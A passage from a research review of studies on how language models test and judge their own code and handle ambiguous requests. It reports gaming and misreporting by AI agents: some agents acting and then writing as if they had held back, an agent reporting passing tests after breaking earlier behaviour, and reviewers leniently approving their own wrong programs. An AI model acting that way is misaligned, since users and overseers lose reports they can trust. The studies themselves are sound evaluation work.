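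Three prompting methods did not close the gap either. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. In chain-of-verification, it drafts tests and then answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them. In the third method, it summarises the code first. When the model could see the code, the tests it wrote with each method detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, by 8 to 26 points depending on the model and method. With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set still detected fewer faults.

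In another condition, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, as it would when a developer asks an assistant for a function and then for tests. Detection was 8 to 18 points lower than with the description alone. For every model, this drop was within three points of the drop when the same program appeared in a fresh prompt. Self-attribution bias therefore seems to have added little to the drop, most of which came from seeing the code at all. The experiment did not compare a model's own code with another model's, so it doesn't measure self-preference.

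Konstantinou and colleagues explain the result as a shared misinterpretation, where the tests confirm the interpretation that produced the code. They did not directly measure whether the oracles were correct. The combination of more triggering and less detection is good indirect evidence that many were wrong, but the model may have either misread the description the same way twice or taken the expected result from the program in front of it. Copying from the program is reasonable when writing regression tests, which record what a program does now so that developers notice if a later change alters it.

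Copying seems the better explanation for the gap, because the same models wrote better tests when they couldn't see the program. A misreading that a model made every time would spoil the tests equally with or without the code in view, so it wouldn't contribute to the gap. Such misreadings would be among the roughly 75% of faults that the tests missed even without the code. Writing the test first therefore wouldn't help if the model matched customers by email every time it read the request, but it could help if the model sometimes matched them by name and address, because that reading might appear in the test and conflict with the code.

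The researchers repeated the test-writing on MBPP with descriptions that earlier researchers had weakened in three ways. Tests written from the weakened description alone still detected more faults than tests written from the description and code together. The difference was 14.0 points when the description left out information, 11.6 when it used vaguer words, and 10.6 when its syntax and formatting were changed. For some models, tests from the weakened descriptions alone even detected more faults than tests from the original descriptions.

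That is encouraging for writing tests first, even when the description is poor. But these runs don't show whether a model carries its reading of an ambiguous request from code to tests. The faulty programs apparently came from the original descriptions, so none of them reflected an interpretation of the weakened text. The tests were also still judged against the original correct program, so a test based on another reasonable reading would count as missing the fault.

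### Misread sentences, gaps and untested inputs

A test suite can also miss a fault because it doesn't include the relevant input. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked six coding agents to write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. They measured the share of tests that passed on the correct program and the share of *mutants* that those tests caught. A mutant is a copy of the program in which the experimenters deliberately broke one requirement.

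Claude Opus 5 did best. About 96% of its tests passed on the correct program, but they caught only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four agents caught less than 40%. In one mutant, a search command that should accept several files ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught the error because it had tested the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tested it with one and missed it. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while writing its tests, which removes most doubt about what the program should do, raised the share of mutants it caught only from 37.7% to 38.1%. When a specification is this clear, most missed faults come from gaps in testing rather than misreading.

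To get the specifications that clear, Egashira and colleagues had agents write trial programs and tests from each draft, and had another agent decide what had caused each failure. Their categories separate a misread sentence from a specification gap. In the customer example, suppose the correct program keeps both Hales and a generated test expects only Tom. The test fails in the same way whatever the specification says, but the fault lies in a different place each time:

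| What the specification says | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| "Rows with the same name and postal address are duplicates." | The test, which misreads the sentence |
| "Remove duplicate customers." | The specification, which is underspecified |
| "Rows with the same email address are duplicates." | The specification, which contradicts the program |

The agent has to support its decision with a quotation from the specification. To blame the test, it must quote a sentence showing that the expected result does not follow. If no sentence addresses the behaviour, it should normally classify the failure as underspecification. It may call something a contradiction only if it can quote the conflicting sentence and show what the program does instead. The researchers discard any verdict whose quotation does not appear word for word in the specification. A model could check its own work the same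 way. If it had to quote the user's definition of "duplicate" before approving the email version, it would find that the user hadn't given one.

One rule weakens this protection by requiring the agent to blame the test if the "most natural interpretation" of the specification would have avoided the failure, even where the specification doesn't state the behaviour. An agent that found it more natural to identify customers as people could call the email test a misreading, although the request left the choice open. The agent can also run the correct program, so it may know which reading was intended before it decides which one is natural. The procedure is therefore more reliable when a test plainly contradicts a sentence in the specification than when the specification leaves the behaviour open.

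The researchers revised the specification until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests. Ordinary documentation is much less complete. When they replaced their specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutant score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and failures due to underspecification were three times as common per test.

### Reviews with the author hidden

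*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on self-review. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, is built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A coding agent receives 20 requests in a row, each in a new conversation, continuing each time from the code it left behind. After every request, hidden tests based on the project developers' own check the code, but the agent doesn't learn the outcome. On average, ten agents finished 51% of these chains of requests with all the hidden tests passing.

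The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a pass at that point was almost worthless as evidence that the work was right. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run. Since 59% of the wrong submissions followed a passing run, these numbers imply that about 61% of the correct ones did too, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Earlier runs had presumably helped the agents fix some mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". The numbers fit that conclusion, but tests that missed some inputs would produce much the same pattern as tests that expected the wrong results.

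The experimenters then had all ten models review finished programs without telling them who had written each one, and removed identifying details from the project history. Each model had supplied 109 pairs of its own programs, with each pair containing a wrong and a correct attempt at the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 programs and could run each one and write tests before accepting or rejecting it.

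| Reviewer | Own wrong programs accepted | Other models' wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The three GPT reviewers also rejected fewer of their own correct programs (14% to 34%) than of the other models' correct programs (45% to 61%). The effects for GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 were only 4 and 5 points, and the confidence interval for Opus 5 reached zero. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 showed no clear difference. These four accepted more than 90% of all wrong programs, which left little room for extra leniency towards their own.

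Each author's programs were half correct and half incorrect, so the GPT reviewers' preference for their own code cannot be explained by that code usually being better. The incorrect programs came from whichever requests each author had failed, and some models' mistakes may have been harder to spot. But that would not easily explain why the GPT reviewers were also more willing to accept their own correct programs.

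The GPT reviewers favored their own code mostly by being lenient toward it, whether or not it was correct. They accepted their own wrong programs 30 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' wrong programs, and rejected their own correct programs 27 to 31 points less often than other models' correct ones. They accepted at most 66% to 86% of their own correct programs, compared with 68% to 82% of their own wrong ones, so their approval of their own code was almost no evidence that it was correct.

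Without the leniency, the GPT models would still not have been good reviewers, because they also judged other models' code poorly. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which was best at telling correct programs from wrong ones, accepted 77% of wrong programs and rejected 8% of correct ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.2. Testing did not solve the problem either. Nearly all the reviewers' test suites ran and exercised the code, but they passed the correct program and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

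The experiment doesn't show why the GPT models favoured their own programs. They may have responded to a familiar style. Alternatively, they may have judged every program by their own reading of the request, which included requirements that the hidden tests did not check. This would explain why they rejected about half of the other models' correct programs. A model's own programs would tend to meet these requirements because it had written them from the same reading.

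Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the specification alone. These suites passed the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. A suite can often reject a correct program even when most of its tests are valid, because one bad test is enough. For the agents that Egashira and colleagues tested, an average of 88% of tests were valid. At that rate, a suite of ten tests would pass a correct program only 28% of the time if bad tests occurred independently. Cuadron and Gupta's suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs, but these figures are very uncertain because they come from 7 to 20 projects per model.

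Writing tests first therefore has a drawback that the 25% detection rate does not reflect. Konstantinou and colleagues had a correct program and counted a detection only if the test passed on it. A developer without a correct program can't tell whether a failing test means the test or the code is wrong. When the request is ambiguous, though, the failure can still be useful. If the test expects both Hales and the code returns only Tom, the conflict is a reason to ask the user which was meant.

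### Missed errors and choices between readings

The main limit of this evidence is that Cuadron and Gupta worked hard to remove ambiguity. Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests and were told to describe exactly the behaviour the tests required. Three models from different families then compared each specification with the hidden tests, and two of the three rewrote the rejected ones. Only specifications that all three accepted went into the benchmark. A request to remove duplicates, for example, would normally have reached the agent with the rule spelled out. The results therefore mostly show how often a reviewer misses a departure from a stated rule, and are much weaker evidence of how it chooses between two reasonable readings.

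The specifications probably still had some gaps, because the models that audited them could see the hidden tests, and knowing the intended reading can make a vague sentence look clear. No human has yet reviewed the specifications. One model examined 4,787 failed requests, and another reran the doubtful cases. They attributed 795 of the failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, because two model judges had agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check. Still, some of the programs counted as wrong in the review experiment may have been reasonable, and a reviewer would have had good reason to accept those.

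One failure that the researchers traced in detail comes close to a choice between readings of a request. It involves Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, and decorators, which are lines placed above a function to change how the program treats it. One request was for GPT-5.6 to add three decorators, each of which could register a command by itself. The next was to let all three be combined on one function, with no mention of using one alone. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for earlier behaviour to preserve and concluded that there was none, because the decorators had arrived in the latest change. It redesigned them, tested only the combined form, and reported that all 41 of the library's application tests passed. Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything.

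Unlike the model with the customer list, GPT-5.6 noticed the open question. But it settled the question with a bad inference, and its tests covered only the case it had decided to support. Opus 5.5 passed this request in all eight attempts, while Opus 4.8 failed it in all eight. Whether the request was ambiguous depends on how much weight the existing code deserves as context. An engineer who had added the decorators a day earlier would probably have kept their behaviour.

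### What outside feedback recovers

An outside check can supply what the model's own tests lack. After a wrong submission, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent a fixed message that external verification had failed and that it should repair the code to satisfy the specification. The message did not say what was wrong. Across five models, one repair attempt fixed 29% to 45% of the wrong submissions. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the researchers also tried adding the names of the failing tests, and repeating the bare message after each unsuccessful repair:

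| Feedback after a wrong submission | Repaired by GPT-5.6 | Repaired by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| The same message with the names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |

A single message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code, without any message, did not make the next request more likely to succeed. In the main benchmark, where every repair takes place in a new conversation, one message after each failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

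The researchers sometimes sent the same message after a correct submission. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra resubmitted their code unchanged only about 1% of the time, and their edits broke it in fewer than 2% of cases. This shows that a model's willingness to revise its code is no sign that it has found a mistake.

For the customer list, a bare "verification failed" might lead the model to look for email addresses that differ only in capital letters. The name of a failing test, such as "keeps people who share an email", would show that the problem is the model's reading of the task. Whoever wrote that test supplied this information and had to know what the user wanted.

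A test written independently of the model's reading of the task can also be out of date. In another case that Cuadron and Gupta traced, earlier requests had removed a colon from a library's output format, but two of the project's visible tests still required it. Claude Fable 5, asked only to add an unrelated function, saw those tests fail and put the colon back. All 87 visible tests then passed, but two hidden tests for the newer format failed.

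A model may also fail to follow a test that shows the intended reading. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used 20 kinds of underspecified task, including "Remove duplicates from a list". For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], a program could keep the order of first appearance and return [3, 1, 2], or sort the values and return [1, 2, 3]. The model received the same description and three example inputs twice, with only the expected outputs changed. It succeeded if each of its two programs followed the intended rule on new inputs.

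Five open models succeeded in 11% to 66% of cases. Given only the description, the strongest, Qwen3.8-27B, followed the first rule of each pair 81% of the time and the second 15%. Adding example inputs without outputs raised the second figure only to 21%, while adding the expected outputs raised it to 70%. When the prompt stated the second rule in words, the model followed it every time. These were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and stronger ones may well infer a rule from examples more reliably. A user who adds a test for Beth Hale would still be wise to write next to it that two people may share an email address.

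## Studies of ambiguous requests

To reconsider its first reading of a request, a model would have to detect that another reading is possible, or at least have lower confidence in its answer. It would then have to identify the other reading. A few studies test these abilities on ambiguous requests.

### Noticing that a request is ambiguous

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 factual questions, each with one right answer, and removed a detail that the answer depends on. An example in their instructions changes a question about a language of the Jammu region to one about a language of "that region". The sensible response is to ask which region is meant. Across 2,695 responses from five models, the model asked for the missing detail, pointed out the problem or declined to answer only 23 times (0.9%). GPT-4.1 never did any of these, although it answered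 94.8% of the original questions correctly.

The prompt probably explains part of this, because it required one short sentence containing only the answer. The result shows what models do when instructed just to answer, as they are in a lot of software, not that they were unable to see the gap.

Agents that are free to ask questions do better, but they still do not do well. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that means the agent should stop and explain why, or ask a question. About 30 pairs involve an ambiguous action. The grading instructions give the example "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the clear version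 and holds back on the other, so an agent that always asks or never asks scores zero.

On the ambiguous actions, pass rates ranged from 19.2% of pairs (GPT-4o) to 53.3% (GLM-5). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model across all eight categories, passed only 33.3%. The ranking is unreliable because there were so few pairs, but no model was close to dependable. Most failures came from models going ahead when the action was ambiguous. On average, their success rate was 37 percentage points higher on the clear versions than on the ambiguous ones.

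An agent can also avoid harm without noticing a problem. Across all eight categories, in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it neither took the critical action nor mentioned a problem. It may have stalled for an unrelated reason, and the user would not learn that anything was unclear. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then wrote as if it had held back, much as a model might delete Beth Hale's row and then ask whether she counts as a duplicate. Agents raised a problem about as often on tasks that would change something (63.0% of replies) as on tasks that only called for a report (62.0%).

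In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether a request was ambiguous. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who compared answers of similar quality.) Their benchmark, Orchid, contains 1,304 Python tasks and four ambiguous rewrites of each, for a total of 5,216 rewrites. The ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, a phrase with several meanings, an unclear sentence structure, or a missing detail. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewrites, and people checked 1,312 of them individually.

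One rewrite asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program could keep the first copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 5]. The customer request has the same ambiguity. If the model matched rows by email and dropped every row with a match, it would remove both Hales from the list.

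When asked, most of the models flagged most of the ambiguous requirements, but they flagged most of the clear ones as well. For words with several meanings in the 164 tasks taken from HumanEval+, GPT-4 flagged 78.7% of the ambiguous requirements, but only 55.2% of its flags were right. If there were as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, it must also have flagged about 64% of the clear ones:

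78.7% × (1 − 0.552) ÷ 0.552 ≈ 64%

The likelihood ratio is therefore 78.7 ÷ 64, or about 1.2, so a flag from GPT-4 was only weak evidence that a requirement was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of the same ambiguous requirements, and 50.8% of its flags were right, which gives a ratio of about 1.03. Some of these false alarms may have been reasonable, because the researchers had removed example inputs and outputs from the original requirements, which could have left real gaps.

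A more informative measure is whether a model could say what the requirement might mean. On the same rewrites, GPT-4 offered plausible readings or a choice of clarifications 44.5% of the time, and Claude 3.5 did so 59.8% of the time. No model reached 64% on any type of ambiguity. These are old models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, but even they could often state the alternatives when asked. This agrees with what *Knowing but Not Showing* found, that models can recognise ambiguity and still answer without mentioning it.

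### Confidence and repeated answers

Even if a model doesn't mention an ambiguity, its confidence might reveal it. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 measures of uncertainty. Some use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Others compare several answers to the same question, combine these two methods, or use the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

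Answers to ambiguous questions tended to look more certain than wrong answers to ordinary questions. The researchers' explanation is that a model that doesn't know a fact spreads its guesses over several answers, while a model that has settled on one interpretation can answer confidently and consistently within it. A simple measure of consistency shows how this happens:

Uncertainty of an answer = share of the other answers that differ from it

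In an invented example, a model receives each of two requests ten times:

| Request | The ten answers | Uncertainty of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| "When did this bridge open?" (the model doesn't know) | 1931 five times, 1934 three times, 1937 twice | 5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.56 |
| "Remove the duplicate customers from this list" | The email version ten times | 0 ÷ 9 = 0 |

This measure finds no ambiguity in the customer list request, but the agreement shows only how strongly the model favors one reading, not which one the user meant. If the model chose the email reading 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, all ten answers would follow it in about 35% of trials (0.9¹⁰). At 99%, all ten would do so in about 90% of trials.

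Disagreement among a model's answers can also be misleading. A model asked to name a desert animal may give ten different answers that are all correct. If *N* correct answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/*N*, and a measure based on probability gives an uncertainty of log *N* even though none of the answers is wrong.

To compare the measures, Goloburda and colleagues discarded the answers that each one rated least certain, up to 75% of them, and tracked the quality of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is

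PRR = (area for the measure − area for random order) ÷ (area for perfect order − area for random order)

where each area lies under the curve of average quality against the share discarded. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Every measure got worse, averaged over the five models, when the researchers mixed the ambiguous questions with the clear ones. Answers to the ambiguous questions counted as wrong unless the model had asked for clarification or declined to answer.

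For stated confidence, the researchers showed the model the question again with its earlier answer, labelled as its guess, and asked for the probability that the guess was correct. The results varied widely:

| Model | Stated confidence, clear questions only | Stated confidence, clear and ambiguous questions | Best other measure, clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.764 | 0.530 | 0.514 |
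| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.572 | 0.528 | 0.442 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.437 | 0.415 | 0.434 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.333 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.305 | 0.425 |

Stated confidence was the best measure for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen, so these models seem to detect some of the ambiguity when re-evaluating an answer. GPT-4.1 was the best of the five models at giving low ratings to its wrong answers on clear questions, but the worst once ambiguous questions were included. In the mixed set, 539 of its 567 wrong answers were to ambiguous questions, so the low score must mostly reflect those. A developer who tested GPT-4.1's self-ratings only on clear questions would get a very misleading idea of how well they work on ambiguous ones.

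Saparina and Lapata tested whether a model's repeated answers include the readings it misses. They gave Qwen3-4B the 131 ambiguous test questions from Ambrosia, a set of database requests with two or three valid answers each. With an ordinary prompt and one attempt, the model produced 21.2% of the valid answers on average. Five attempts raised this to 24.2%, and ten did not raise it further. Even with ten attempts, the model never found every valid answer to a question. Ten attempts helped a little more on questions about passages of text, where the share of questions for which the model found every valid answer rose from 10.6% to 18.7%. Some of the missing answers to the database questions may be failures to write the query, since Qwen3-4B is a small model and answered only 56.3% of the clear database questions correctly on one attempt.

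The Orchid results are more favourable to repeated sampling. Yang and colleagues had models write five programs for each requirement and measured the conflict rate, the share of program pairs that gave different results on at least one test. On the HumanEval+ tasks, GPT-4's rate rose from 14.1% for clear requirements to 28.3% for ambiguous ones, and Qwen-2.5-Coder's from 5.7% to 22.1%. The researchers reasonably suggest treating such conflicts as a sign that the requirement needs clarifying.

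The absence of a conflict is much weaker evidence that a requirement is clear. If a model picks one of two readings with probability *p* each time, two programs follow different readings with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If different readings caused all of GPT-4's 14-point rise, it might have chosen the less favoured reading about 8% of the time on every task, or it might have been evenly split on 28% of the tasks and stuck to one reading on the rest. In the second case, sampling would not detect most of the ambiguous requirements.

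Yang and colleagues also report that ambiguity lowered the share of programs that passed the original tests by an average of 7.22 percentage points across six models. On the tasks from BigCodeBench, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 27 to 32 points for every type of ambiguity, while no other model's fell by more than about 10. A drop this uniform looks more like a problem with the prompts or output processing than an effect of ambiguity. Excluding GPT-4's results on those tasks, the average drop is about 4.4 points. The tests also accept only the original meaning, so a program that correctly follows another reasonable reading counts as a failure.

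### Training a model to list readings

Since repeated attempts rarely produce the other readings, Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list them in one response. It writes up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. The training data only has to contain the valid answers to each question, not descriptions of the interpretations, and the reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

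Reward for an ambiguous question = valid answers found ÷ all valid answers

Reward for a clear question = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

Each answer in a response can count towards only one valid answer, so repeating a reading earns nothing extra. Suppose the customer request has two valid answers, the email version and the version based on names and addresses. A response with only the email version earns ½, and one with both earns 1. A response that added a third list, treating everyone called Hale as one customer, would still earn 1, because the reward doesn't penalise spurious readings of ambiguous questions. If the request had specified email addresses, a response with only the email version would earn 1, and one with both versions would earn ½.

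The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and with two larger commercial models, all of which were told to look for ambiguity and list the readings. The questions are from Ambrosia.

| Model | Ambiguous questions with every valid answer found | Clear questions with the right answer found | Share of answers to clear questions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
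| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 14.5% | 75.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort, instructions only | 16.0% | 82.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

GPT-5.4 found nearly as many of the right answers to Ambrosia's clear questions as the small trained model did, and fell far behind only on the ambiguous ones. The small model's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come merely from learning how the dataset's queries are written. Training may still have taught it which kinds of ambiguity Ambrosia contains. On AmbiQT, a set of database questions that it had not trained on, it found every valid answer 49.1% of the time, up from 9.3% before training. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 38.2% with instructions alone. The skill carries over to AmbiQT, but the advantage over a good model without this training is smaller there than the Ambrosia figures suggest.

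The training also made the model give more unnecessary alternatives in some settings. On clear questions about passages of text, the trained model found the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right, which implies that it gave more than two answers to a typical question that had one. This result depends on the training mix, in which the researchers had repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. When they trained on the original mix instead, 82.1% of the answers to clear questions were right, but the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every valid answer fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. A developer therefore has to decide whether missed readings or spurious ones are worse for the user.

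### Listing readings or asking the requester

A clarifying question can establish what a particular user meant, while a list of interpretations does so only once the user picks one. Saparina and Lapata compared the two methods using a simulated user. One model wrote a clarifying question, a larger model predicted all the replies a user might give, and the first model answered the original request once for each reply. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which each method found every valid answer.

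| Method | Database requests | Questions about passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asks without listing readings first | 8.4% | 36.6% |
| Trained model lists readings, then asks | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Trained model lists readings and answers each | 74.1% | 61.0% |

Some of the clarifying questions addressed the wrong point, and the simulated user sometimes overlooked a possible reply. Working out the possible interpretations before asking clearly helped. For example, a model that hadn't considered matching customers by name and address might ask which columns to keep, and the reply wouldn't resolve Beth Hale's case.

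The comparison is weaker evidence that listing is better than asking. Methods score higher for covering every reading, but a real user usually wants one answer. A real user can also supply a meaning the model did not list, such as one row per household, whereas the simulated user relied partly on the model's own list. Saparina and Lapata did not ask people which method they preferred. They suggest combining the two by offering the readings as choices and letting the user write in another.

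The comparison also left out clear requests, where asking is most wasteful. GPT-4's results on Orchid suggest how often a model might ask needlessly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and a model asks a question whenever it thinks a request is ambiguous, at the rates GPT-4 showed for words with several meanings. It would ask about 79 of the ambiguous requests and about 575 of the 900 clear ones, so 88% of its questions would be needless and users would soon learn to dismiss them.

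Whether the model should ask or give both versions also depends on how the answer will be used. If the model is only returning a copy of the customer list, it can give both versions and say how they differ, because the user can ignore an unnecessary list in a few seconds, while an unnecessary question holds up the work until someone replies. If it is about to delete rows from a live database, it should ask first, because the two versions require different deletions and the user may not notice a missing customer until much later.

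### The missing experiment

Only one of these studies, by Goloburda and colleagues, had models judge their own first reading. Its stated-confidence test showed each model its earlier answer to an ambiguous question and asked whether that answer was correct. But the models did not rate other models' answers or answers based on another reading, so the test can't separate self-preference from general overconfidence. The questions were also ambiguous because they lacked a detail, and they did not offer two definite readings to compare.

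In the other studies, the graders were told what to look for. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade every agent's final replies, including its own, but its prompt stated whether the agent was supposed to act or hold back. To check for bias, they had models from two other families regrade GPT-5.5's replies. GPT-5.5's overall score was 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 51.2% and 55.2% with the others, so there was no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured a model from its own family. This is useful evidence about grading to a stated standard, but not about how a judge behaves when it has to choose the interpretation itself.

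None of these studies varies both who wrote an output and which reading it follows. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. The experimenters collect requests with exactly two readings that people have confirmed are reasonable, and choose data for which the readings give different results.
2. They give each request to the judge model several times, without hints, to find its usual first reading.
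3. They tell the judge model which reading to follow and have it write a correct output for each. Another model does the same. Software tests confirm that all four outputs correctly carry out their readings.
4. The judge sees the original request with one output at a time and no mention of the intended reading. It may approve the output, reject it, or reply that the verdict depends on what the user meant.
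5. The experimenters repeat the fourth step with the output placed in the judge's own earlier turn, to measure the effect of self-attribution separately.

The approval rates would distinguish three kinds of bias in a judge that first reads "duplicate" as "same email address". The figures in this table are invented.

| Customer list | Judge favours its reading | Judge favours its own work | Judge favours its own work only when it follows its reading |
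|---|---|---|---|
| Email version, written by the judge | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Email version, written by the other model | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Name-and-address version, written by the judge | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Name-and-address version, written by the other model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The third kind of bias is the one that would show self-preference protecting a first reading in particular. The experimenters could measure it as

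(judge's email version − other model's email version) − (judge's name-and-address version − other model's name-and-address version)

which is 30 percentage points in the last column and zero in the other two.

A judge might also approve the email version more often because it is the more natural reading, not because the judge adopted it first. Checking this requires a second judge that usually starts from names and addresses. If both judges favour the email version, the reading itself is probably the reason. If each favours the version it would have produced, a judge's first reading affects its verdict.

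The experimenters should also settle the meaning of some requests by adding a sentence, such as a note that the list is for posting one catalogue to each person. A judge that still approves the email version has missed the context, and its verdicts on the ambiguous requests would be hard to interpret. Finally, they should ask the judge in a separate conversation to list the possible readings. If it can list both but approves the email version without mentioning the other, it has ratified the output despite being able to find the alternative. The experimenters would have to report such approvals separately, because a judge can ratify an output without showing self-preference.

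Ambrosia already provides much of the material for such an experiment. It has ambiguous database requests with written interpretations and a correct query for each interpretation, so experimenters could check outputs by running them. Each judge would still need to write its own version of every query.

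## Judging by vague criteria and rules

A request can be clear while the standard for judging the result is vague. For example, a user might ask for one row per email address, and the developer might tell a judge to approve the list if it is "helpful". One judge may approve any list that follows the instruction, while another may also expect a warning that Beth Hale is missing because she shares an address with Tom. If the judge is the model that wrote the list, it may interpret "helpful" as it did when writing, in which case the list will almost certainly pass. None of the experiments below were designed to test this, but they show how much a verdict can depend on how the judge interprets the standard.

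### Adding the missing context

An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that suits most people may be a bad one for somebody with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the judge missing details like this as invented follow-up questions and answers. They tried this on 1,881 requests from five datasets used to compare models. Each request had about nine follow-up questions, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each.

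Three people or five language models then judged two models' answers against each other. The researchers excluded the two models under comparison as judges to avoid self-preference. The table gives the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the remaining verdicts were ties. Agreement is the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict.

| Who saw the context | Agreement, model judges | GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins, model judges | Agreement, people | GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins, people |
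|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68.0% | 39.1% / 53.0% | 70.7% | 40.2% / 48.8% |
| Judges only | 78.3% | 53.7% / 46.0% | 75.0% | 40.9% / 50.5% |
| Judges and both models | 74.5% | 68.1% / 31.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% / 33.0% |

Context raised agreement among the model judges by about 3 to 10 percentage points across three pairs of models. People's agreement rose too, but only one of the six increases was statistically reliable.

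When only the judges saw the context and the answers stayed the same, the model judges switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o. People's preferences hardly changed until the answers changed too. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check each stated detail, which magnifies small differences between answers. This fits the fall in the model judges' ties from 7.9% to 0.3%. GPT-4o may also have chosen context details that its own answers already suited. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because context chosen the same way hardly affected people's preferences on its own, although they judged only 100 requests in each condition.

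Anyone who answers a question without context has to assume something about the reader. To find out what GPT-4o assumes, researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant its ordinary answers would be to different kinds of people. The answers suited beginners with some basic knowledge better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged readers best. Human ratings of a small sample correlated moderately with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the finding about income is weakly supported.

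These ratings show which readers GPT-4o's answers suit, but they don't show which reader a judge has in mind. The model judges must have assumed something about the reader too, because learning more about that person reversed their preference. A model probably assumes much the same reader when it writes and when it judges. If so, a microbiologist who asked how antibiotics work could get a beginner's explanation, and the model would judge it helpful.

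### Rubrics that a judge writes for itself

A common way to make a vague standard more precise is to have the judge write a rubric before it sees the answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs of answers from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *RubricBench* selected pairs in which superficial features could easily mislead a judge. Each pair comes with a human preference and a rubric that experts derived strictly from the instructions in the request.

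The same judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared the answers in each pair using criteria from different sources:

| Source of the criteria | Pairs in which the judge chose the answer people preferred |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% |
| The judge, from the request alone | 59.0% |
| Experts | 83.1% |
| A bank of criteria learned from preferences | 82.8% |

With its own rubrics, the judge was 24.1 percentage points less accurate than with the experts' rubrics, and only nine points more accurate than guessing. The small gain over using no rubric did not hold across five judges, whose average accuracy was 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without any.

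Sun and colleagues argue that a self-written rubric usually describes a good answer in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", which may fit both answers. An expert's rubric is more likely to include the point on which the answers differ. The experts worked from the same instructions the judge had, so the judge failed to extract the right criteria from text available to it. The experts may also have shared some tastes with the people who chose the better answers, an advantage the judge could not have gained by rereading the instructions.

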